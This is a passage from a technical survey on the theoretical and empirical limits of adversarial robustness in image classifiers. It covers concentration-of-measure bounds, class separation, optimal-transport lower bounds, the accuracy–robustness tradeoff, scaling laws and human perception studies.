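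Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that image classes may lie on surfaces with no volume, which would make $U$ infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel to give the classes some volume. But noise of up to eight brightness steps in either direction guarantees only that $U$ is below $16^{3072}$. If $U$ were close to that limit, the bound would apply only at radii above about 52, which is nearly the length of the cube's diagonal, 55.

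### Measuring concentration from samples

A more direct test is to measure how slowly an error set can grow in real data. The quantity of interest is the smallest probability that an expanded set can have if the original set has a probability of at least $\alpha$:

$$h(\alpha, \varepsilon) = \inf\{\Pr[E_\varepsilon] : \Pr[E] \ge \alpha\}.$$

No classifier with a clean risk of at least $\alpha$ can have an adversarial risk below $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$. The highest robustness such classifiers can reach, called their intrinsic robustness, is therefore $1 - h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$.

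Nobody knows the distribution of natural images or can search through every possible set. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced the distribution with a sample of images and searched only sets with a simple shape. For the maximum norm, each set was everything outside $T$ boxes. A more complicated region could wind between the sample images, so that it seems to grow slowly on the sample but grows quickly on new images. They saw a large gap of this kind when they tried regions defined by neural networks. For boxes, they proved that the estimate converges to the true value as $T$ grows, if the sample contains at least $T^4$ images.

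In practice, the search is a heuristic that groups images from the densest parts of the data into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. On CIFAR-10, with $\alpha$ set to 5% and a radius of 8/255, the best error set contained 5.9% of the test images, and 18.1% after it was expanded by that radius. A well-known adversarially trained model had an adversarial risk of 53% at the same radius.

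Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched half-spaces instead, because these are the slowest-growing sets for Gaussian data. If a half-space is the set where $w \cdot x + b \le 0$, the maximum-norm distance to it from a point outside is

$$\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

For a good half-space, this distance varies widely between images, so few of them lie just outside it. The search takes its candidates for $w$ from the directions in which the images vary most.

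Suppose, for example, that the error set is the 5% of images with the highest average brightness. Changing each pixel by at most 8/255 can raise an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Only images already within 0.03 of the cutoff can reach the error set, however many pixels they have.

The two methods can be compared on artificial Gaussian data, where the right answer is known. In 784 dimensions, with $\alpha = 5\%$ and a radius of one standard deviation, the true value of $h$ is 26.0%. Half-spaces gave 26.4%, while boxes gave 89.8%. On CIFAR-10, with a clean risk of at least 5% in every case, the lowest adversarial risks that the two methods found were:

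| Radius | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Adversarial risk is at least the clean risk of 5%, and at a perturbation size of 8/255, concentration of measure can add at most about one percentage point. Any region that a search finds gives an upper bound on $h$, apart from sampling error. The method can therefore show that data are not concentrated enough to make vulnerability unavoidable, but a high estimate would not show that they are.

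These results prove that a robust error region exists. A classifier that is wrong inside the region and right everywhere else would have a clean risk of about 5% and an adversarial risk of 6.3%. But building it requires knowing the true label of every possible image, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any training method could learn such a classifier.

The claim is also narrow, since a perfect classifier has no error set to expand. The measurement shows only that, on CIFAR-10, a 5% error rate is not enough by itself to put most images close to an error.

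### Taking labels into account

The slowest-growing error set can lie where a trained classifier is unlikely to fail. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, show this with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, on either side of a flat boundary. The optimal error set is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, well away from the boundary. Points there are the easiest to classify, and a trained classifier would be more likely to make mistakes near the boundary. The function $h$ does not depend on how the points are labelled.

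Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to error sets whose images people find ambiguous. A dataset called CIFAR-10H records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. If $\eta_y$ is the share of them who chose label $y$, and $c$ is the official label, the image's label uncertainty is

$$1 - \eta_c + \max_{y \neq c} \eta_y.$$

An image scores 0 if everyone chooses the official label, and 0.2 if 90% choose it and the other 10% all choose the same other label. A score above 1 means another label was more popular than the official one. The average over all test images was below 0.1, but the images that leading robust models got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23.

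Zhang and Evans then required the error set to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8% on clean images, this lowered the estimated limit on robustness at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best trained model at the time reached 66%.

The 82% figure is not a firm limit, because it covers only classifiers whose mistakes are about as ambiguous as those of current models, and a better search might raise it, just as searching over half-spaces improved on searching over boxes. Ambiguous images are too few to account for much of the remaining gap. Letting one model decline to classify the most ambiguous 2% of images raised its robust accuracy only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

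### Localized and well-separated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They use the corrupted-instance definition, so the label has to stay the same throughout the radius. Their first theorem says that at least one class must be localized, which means that nearly all of its probability lies in a set $S$ with

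$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-d\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $C$. The paper calls such a class "concentrated", but this is a different property from concentration of measure.

The proof compares volumes. Let the inputs lie in a ball $B$ of radius 1, and suppose a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most $\delta$ at Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$. For at least one class, a share of at least $1-\delta$ must then be safe. Those safe points lie inside the region $A$ that receives the class's label, at least $\varepsilon$ from its edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes, limits the size of this inner set $S$:

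$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/d} \le \mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/d} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/d}.$$

Since $A$ fits inside $B$, the right-hand side is at most $(1-\varepsilon)\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/d}$. This gives $\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le (1-\varepsilon)^d\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-d\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)$. With 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the safe set takes up less than $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of $A$.

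Localization is less demanding than it sounds. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.99 has less than $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. The theorem assumes that the data stay at least $\varepsilon$ from the edge of the input space, which already localizes them to this degree. Finding that a class is localized is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

Localized classes can also overlap, in which case even an accurate classifier may be impossible, so the second theorem requires them to be well separated. Suppose each class $k$ has at least $1-\delta$ of its probability in a set $S_k$, and at most $\gamma$ of its probability within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Pal and colleagues call such data strongly concentrated, but this report calls it strongly localized to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. A classifier with an adversarial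 risk of at most $\delta + \gamma$ then exists. It gives label $k$ to the points within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$, leaving out any overlaps. Most inputs from class $k$ lie in $S_k$ and more than $2\varepsilon$ from the other sets, so a change of at most $\varepsilon$ keeps them within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ and of no other set. The argument depends on the gaps between the sets, not their volumes.

#### An example on the sphere

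Pal and colleagues give an example in which the sphere bound of Shafahi's group does not limit robustness. Two equally common classes lie on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point $P$, measured along the surface, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere.

The ring of points at distance $t$ from $P$ has a size proportional to $\sin^{d-2} t$. In high dimensions the ring is far larger at the rim of the cap than near its centre, so spreading class 1 evenly over the cap would put nearly all of it near the rim. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues give class 1 a density proportional to $1/\sin^{d-2} t$. The two factors cancel, so the distance from $P$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1.

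A flat cut along the rim separates the classes perfectly. At radius 0.01, only class 1 points between 0.09 and 0.1 from $P$ can cross it, and they make up 10% of the class. Almost all of class 2 is about a quarter of the way around the sphere from $P$, so hardly any of it can cross. The adversarial risk is therefore about 5%.

Moving the cut outward to 0.12 makes all of class 1 safe and, in 500 dimensions, leaves less than one part in $10^{400}$ of class 2 misclassified or vulnerable. The sphere bound places no limit on class 1, because the density of class 1 is infinite at $P$. The bound does not apply to class 2, because the class 2 label covers more than half of the sphere.

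### What happens at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localized real image classes are and whether this changes with resolution. They used 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food, and 17,411 AI-generated images to be classified by which of ten generators made them. They shrank large originals to several sizes, so the subject matter was the same at every resolution.

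For each class, they drew a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and calculated $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/d$. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is then $e^{-\lambda}$. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.054. With classes this localized, the cube bound would give no guarantee at 96 × 96 until the root-mean-square change reached about 96% of the full brightness range.

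These volumes are rough estimates. A 96 × 96 image has 27,648 dimensions, and the method needs more images than that. The researchers had only 300 photographs of each kind of seed, so they made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering. These copies probably fill much less space than 30,000 different photographs would. Much of the shrinkage was also common to all the classes, since $\lambda$ for the whole seed dataset reached 2.31. The boxes do not show whether the classes are well separated, which the paper describes as generally intractable to test.

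The team then attacked 16 models at each of four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Each model combined one of four architectures with one of four kinds of training or defence. The table gives the root-mean-square change, in brightness steps out of 255, needed to fool the most robust model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Average λ at 32 × 32 | Average λ at 96 × 96 | Change needed at 64 × 64 | Change needed at 400 × 400 |
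|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated images | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.2 | 0.45 |

As the resolution rose, the classes became more localized, but the attacks needed a smaller change per pixel. The total Euclidean length of the change still rose, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds, but the length of a typical image rose about sixfold. These results do not contradict Pal's theorems, since localization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

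Attackers had to change an image only a little more to make the model give a particular wrong label than to make it give any wrong label. At 400 × 400, the mean squared change was on average 2.2 to 3.9 times as large, depending on the dataset.

#### Why the cause is still open

An earlier experiment by Shafahi's group suggests that higher resolution alone need not make images more vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks trained on the larger digits were much easier to fool. But a classifier can average each block and then classify the result as a small digit, and averaging never increases the root-mean-square change. They used this kind of correspondence between large and small digits to prove that the best attainable robustness per pixel is the same at every size. Adversarially trained networks behaved much as the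 theorem predicts.

A classifier of real photographs could shrink its input in the same way and have roughly the same robustness and accuracy as the low-resolution model. This suggests that the networks or their training at least partly cause the trend in the table. It doesn't settle the question, because the high-resolution models were typically more accurate, and the fine detail they rely on may be inherently easier to disturb.

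The number of values a network receives cannot be the whole explanation either. The models built on CLIP first resize every image to 224 × 224, yet the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended models on the seeds still fell tenfold between the lowest and highest resolutions. The kind of image matters too. Shafahi's group found CIFAR-10 far easier to attack than MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, even after adversarial training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data and network design all remain possible causes.

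### Human vision as an existence proof

Pal and colleagues also appeal to human vision. People recognise objects despite changes that fool neural networks, so a robust classifier of natural images seems to exist already, and theorems that rule one out would not apply to such images. The argument depends on people's answers staying the same when an image changes slightly. Under the error-region definition, it would be circular to take people's answers as the true labels, because people would then be right by definition.

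Small adversarial changes do affect people to some extent. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that they increased errors among people who had limited time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps, people favoured the version that networks rated as more cat-like, but only by a few percentage points more than chance. This shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to these changes, but it doesn't show that people would give the picture a different label, because they were forced to choose between two versions of the same image.

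Larger changes can alter the label. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks to design changes to 224 × 224 photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. When the changes had a Euclidean length of 30, about 90% of answers did not match the original category. When a change was designed to make people see a particular category, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

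Neither random changes of the same length nor changes designed with ordinary networks have this effect on people, so people are also much more vulnerable to changes in some directions than in others. But a length of 30 is large. It is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 brightness steps, and is nearly two and a half times the longest change that a bound of 8/255 would allow at that resolution.

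In a small study for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to label CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their most robust network after an attack at the standard radius of 8/255. From the answers, the researchers estimated that people would label about 90% of all attacked images correctly, compared with 74% for the network. They attribute people's errors on the other 10% to attacks that changed the images so much that the original labels no longer fitted.

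Even this 90% may overstate worst-case human robustness, because the attack was designed to fool a network and, as Gaziv and colleagues point out, nobody can run the same kind of search directly on the human visual system. Human vision is therefore good evidence that classifiers can be more robust than current networks at this radius, but not that they can classify every image correctly.

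## Limits from overlapping classes and the cost in accuracy

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are so similar that an adversary can turn either one into the same third image. A classifier gives that image a single label, so it must fail on at least one of the two photographs. This limit applies even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered images, and it does not depend on concentration of measure. It assumes the corrupted-instance definition, under which the correct label is always the original image's label.

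### Conflicts as a matching problem

Two inputs from different classes conflict if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, because their midpoint is then within $\varepsilon$ of both. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and four equally likely inputs lie on a line, with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1.5 and 10. The input at 1.5 conflicts with both class A inputs, and the input at 10 conflicts with neither.

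The two conflicts together force only one error. A classifier that answers "A" below 6 and "B" above it fails only on the input at 1.5, so its adversarial risk is 25%. No classifier can do better, because the conflict between 0 and 1.5 forces at least one error.

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. If we pair up conflicting inputs from the two classes, using each input at most once, every pair forces a separate error. So if $k$ is the largest possible number of pairs, every classifier makes at least $k$ errors. Some classifier makes exactly $k$, because König's theorem, a result about matchings in graphs, guarantees a set of $k$ inputs that includes at least one member of every conflicting pair. A classifier can misclassify those $k$ inputs and classify all the others robustly, since no two of the others conflict.

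Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this to continuous distributions. Pair all of class A with all of class B, at a cost of 0 for each conflicting pair and 1 for any other pair, and let $C$ be the lowest possible average cost. If the two classes are equally common,

$$\text{lowest possible adversarial risk} = \frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

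In the example, the best pairing matches 0 with 1.5 at a cost of 0, and 3 with 10 at a cost of 1. This gives $C = 1/2$ and a lowest risk of 1/4, as before. At a radius of 3.5, the inputs at 3 and 10 also conflict, so $C$ falls to 0 and no classifier can do better than guessing. Pydi and Jog later found a simpler proof of the formula.

### Bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. In the maximum norm, the lowest possible risk was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image into the same grey.

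The Euclidean bounds are more informative. The adversary needed a much larger radius on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce every classifier to guessing, so the CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart. Yet adversarial training stopped working at a radius of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST. Overlap between these sample images therefore can't explain why CIFAR-10 is harder for networks.

### Three or more classes

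With more than two classes, counting conflicting pairs is no longer enough. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, consider classifiers that give each label a probability. An image's guaranteed probability is the lowest probability that its correct label receives anywhere within the radius. If one point is within the radius of several images from different classes, their guaranteed probabilities add up to at most 1, because the label probabilities at that point add up to 1.

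For example, suppose three equally likely images, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the adversary can move each one within a radius of 1. If the sides are 1.7 long, the adversary can move all three images to the centre. The guaranteed probabilities of correct classification then average at most 1/3, so the error rate is at least 2/3. If the sides are 1.9 long, the adversary can still move any two images to a common point, but the centre is 1.10 from each corner and out of range. A classifier can then guarantee each image a probability of 1/2, which lowers the error rate to 1/2.

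Earlier multiclass bounds covered only the error rate. The 2025 paper extends them to other measures of loss, including cross-entropy, which most networks are trained to minimise. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. In the triangle example, its lowest possible average is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ in the first case and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in the second. An exact calculation must consider every group of classes. Leaving out the larger groups saves computation and still gives a valid bound, though possibly a weaker one.

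### A problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

Overlap can also force a choice between clean accuracy and robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can have both. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One reliable feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

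With $d = 3072$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.054$, a single weak feature predicts the label with only 52% accuracy. But the average of all $d$ weak features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or about 0.11, can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The attack hardly affects the reliable feature, because its two possible values are 2 apart. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

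Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under this attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose reliable feature is $+1$ but whose weak features follow the pattern of class $-1$. Without an attack, these inputs all come from class $-1$ and make up 5% of it. Under attack, 95% of class $+1$ looks the same, which is 19 times as many inputs. A classifier has to label such inputs $-1$ to be accurate without an attack, but $+1$ to be robust. More training data does not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

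The conflict can arise even without a reliable feature that is sometimes wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes with opposite means. If the features are independent with variance 1, an adversary bounded in the maximum norm can erase every feature whose mean is no larger than the radius. With one feature of mean 2 and 3,072 features of mean 0.05, the lowest possible clean risk is 0.03%. At a radius of 0.05, the lowest possible adversarial risk is 2.6%, and the classifier that achieves it ignores the weak features, which raises its clean risk to 2.3%. The conflict disappears if the adversary's norm matches the shape of the data, because one classifier is then optimal at every radius.

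### Whether real classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such overlap in real images. For each image in four datasets, they measured the maximum-norm distance to the nearest training image from a different class. Accuracy and robustness can conflict only if this distance is at most twice the perturbation radius.

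| Dataset | Usual radius | Twice the radius | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a handful of images from the last two datasets, mostly very noisy ones or duplicates with conflicting labels. Pydi and Jog calculated lowest possible risks above zero for several of these datasets, but Yang and colleagues note that such bounds are zero at the usual radii.

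If classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly robust, by the same argument Pal and colleagues use for well-separated classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy in these datasets comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

This conclusion goes further than the measurements support, because a sample from the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed would pass the same test. With 50,000 inputs and 3,072 weak features, practically every pair would differ by more than 3 in at least one weak feature, while two inputs conflict only if they differ by at most 0.22 in every feature. The nearest-class rule would therefore be perfectly robust on the sample, yet no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy on new inputs. Samples in so many dimensions are sparse enough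 to look well separated even when the distributions they come from overlap.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee robustness on the full distribution. They infer from the test images that close pairs are rare, but close pairs would also be rare in a sample from the constructed problem. The robustness of human vision is better evidence that image classes can still be told apart after small changes.

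Their experiments give more direct evidence that training is part of the problem. Networks trained with three robust methods all did much better on training images than on test images, with or without an attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the methods and improved accuracy on attacked test images.

### How far robustness moves the boundary

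Even where classes do overlap, the loss of accuracy may be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two ideal classifiers for a two-class problem, one with the lowest possible clean risk and the other with the lowest possible adversarial risk at radius $\varepsilon$. They prove that the two decision boundaries are at most a distance of order $\varepsilon$ apart if the clean-risk classifier's boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners.

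This limits what they call geometric accuracy, meaning how far the boundary moves. The effect on clean risk should be smaller. The two classes are equally likely at the original boundary, so an input just beside it is almost equally likely to belong to either class. Moving the boundary by a small distance $t$ therefore adds clean risk of order $t^2$, which is order $\varepsilon^2$ in the smooth case and at most order $\varepsilon$ with corners.

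The theorem requires both classes to have continuous densities and one class to become clearly more likely than the other as inputs move away from the boundary. It also leaves unspecified a constant that, in the smooth case, typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the theorem may guarantee very little for images at the usual radii. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which hardly shrinks with $\varepsilon$ when $d$ is in the thousands.

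Morris and colleagues wrongly describe the result of Tsipras's group as a limit on linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a flat boundary. The 19-to-1 bound holds for any classifier. The two results are still compatible, because the new theorem describes how fast the loss shrinks as the radius approaches zero in a fixed problem, while the older one concerns a radius large enough to reverse every weak feature. The reliable feature in the older result also takes only two values, so it has no continuous density.

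### What trained models lose

In practice, adversarially trained models lose substantial accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy relative to an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, then the results for the most robust model on each benchmark.

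| Benchmark and radius | Robust models | Average loss of clean accuracy | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, attacked | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
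| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The most robust model on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm came out in 2024, the latest year in the comparison. It had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. A hybrid that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one came closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model, falling 4.3 points short.

The architecture comparison is approximate. Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the models and used a related architecture for another 94. With exact matches alone, the average drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points instead of 17.5, while the other averages change by about half a point or less. The ordinary models' scores also come from published work that used different training methods. Accuracy under AutoAttack may be too high, since a stronger attack could find more errors.

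#### Returns from more computing power

More computing power has improved accuracy under attack, but slowly. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* and found that the best accuracy under attack grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much compute would raise an accuracy of 70% to only about 71.6%. Their data covered a hundredfold range of compute. The field as a whole had improved more, from 44% to 71% in about six years, partly through better methods and artificially generated training images.

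Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed formula. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ images, they estimated the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but $E$ does not. In the full version of the formula, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated images. Using the formula to balance model size against data, the researchers reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. They also beat the previous record with the same training compute and a model less than a third the size of the previous record holder.

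The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. The best model used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also covers only one family of networks and one training method, so it doesn't set a limit for classifiers in general.

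### Labels that change inside the radius

All these accuracy figures are based on the assumption that an attacked image keeps its original label, which Bartoldson and colleagues also tested in their human study. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and the OpenAI model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of these images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid.

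For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack seems to have created a recognisable picture of something else. The others were too ambiguous to recognise. Excluding all 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. This estimate is rough because there were only three raters, all of whom worked on the project.

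The invalid images also show that the distances Yang and colleagues measured can overstate how far an image can be changed before people see a different class. No CIFAR-10 training image is within 54 brightness steps of one from another class, yet a change of 8 steps can be enough to make people see a different animal. An altered photograph of a horse can look like a deer without being close, pixel by pixel, to any photograph of a deer in the dataset.

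If a classifier still labeled the altered picture "horse", the benchmark would count that as correct, but under the error-region definition the correct label would be "deer". A classifier can therefore get a perfect benchmark score only by labeling such images differently than people do.

Robust models can't reliably replace people in deciding when a label has changed. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet models confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

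None of the four models agreed with people clearly more often than the others. Their average agreement had to be 50%, because each picture was designed to divide two of the models and each person's choice matched exactly one of them. A fairer comparison covered 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people noticeably more often.

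The study shows that models can withstand small changes to photographs and still draw category boundaries in different places than people do. It does not measure how often labels change within the usual radius, because its pictures were not small alterations of photographs.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

The CIFAR-10 errors fall roughly into three groups. Of the 2,629 images that Bartoldson's model got wrong under attack, it had already mislabelled 632 before any attack. At most 727 more failed because the attack made them invalid. That leaves at least 1,270 images, nearly half the total, that the network labelled correctly at first and still counted as recognisable after the attack. Neither overlapping classes nor changed labels can easily explain these errors, so they are probably shortcomings of the network and its training.

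The other errors may be avoidable. Ordinary models with 99.5% clean accuracy show that most of the 632 initial mistakes were avoidable, at least for a classifier that doesn't also have to be robust. The 727 invalid images came from an attack on one network, and an attack on a different network might change other images. Even a better training method might not remove all the remaining errors. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn from data, but this doesn't make the robust one learnable.

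## Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

A robust classifier may exist but be infeasible to learn from examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial noise. Perhaps no robust classifier exists, perhaps finding one takes too much data or too much computation, or perhaps nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Human vision suggests that robust classifiers of natural images do exist, which would leave the other three reasons. Later work added the possibility that the model has too few parameters.

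### A problem where robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which one training example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. Each of the two classes is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The centres are $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ and is unknown to the learner. Each feature has a standard deviation of up to order $d^{1/4}$.

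Suppose $d = 3072$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the standard deviation is 4. A learner with a single example from the first class can use that example as an estimate of $\theta$ and label each new input by the sign of its inner product with the estimate. Each coordinate of the estimate is mostly noise, but the inner product combines weak evidence from all 3,072 coordinates. It typically has the correct sign and a magnitude of about 3,072, and the rule usually errs on fewer than 0.1% of inputs.

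An adversary who can change every feature by 0.5 can also exploit the noise in the estimate. The estimate's coordinates have an average absolute value of 3.3, so the attack lowers the score by about $0.5 \times 3.3 \times 3072 \approx 5{,}100$, and the rule misclassifies about 98% of inputs. Averaging 16 examples cuts the noise to a quarter. The attack then lowers the score by only about 1,800, and the adversarial risk falls below 0.01%.

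Schmidt and colleagues proved that about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to learn a classifier that is robust at a maximum-norm radius of $\varepsilon$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is not too large or too small. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing at that radius. For 3,072 features, $\sqrt{d}$ is only about 55, so robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, but only modestly more.

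The lower bound needs only one fixed shift for each class, and these shifts need not depend on the classifier. It therefore also applies to a worst-case change in the data distribution, even one not tailored to a particular model.

The gap depends on how the data are distributed. In a second problem from the same paper, every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and is slightly more likely to take the value for its class. Rounding each feature to the nearer value before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough to learn a robust classifier. Linear classifiers without rounding still need many more examples.

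MNIST resembles this second problem, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network made it almost as robust as the best networks then known at a radius of 0.1. No similarly simple method is available for CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with 87% of unaltered ones. More data might close the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, but the experiment does not show whether the cause is too little data or a poor training method.

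### The worst case over all distributions

Learning theorists usually study how many examples are enough for every possible data distribution. This number depends on the class of rules the learner chooses from. The class's VC dimension $v$ is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with $d$ features, $v = d + 1$. If some rule in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning needs about $v/\eta$ examples to reach an error rate of $\eta$.

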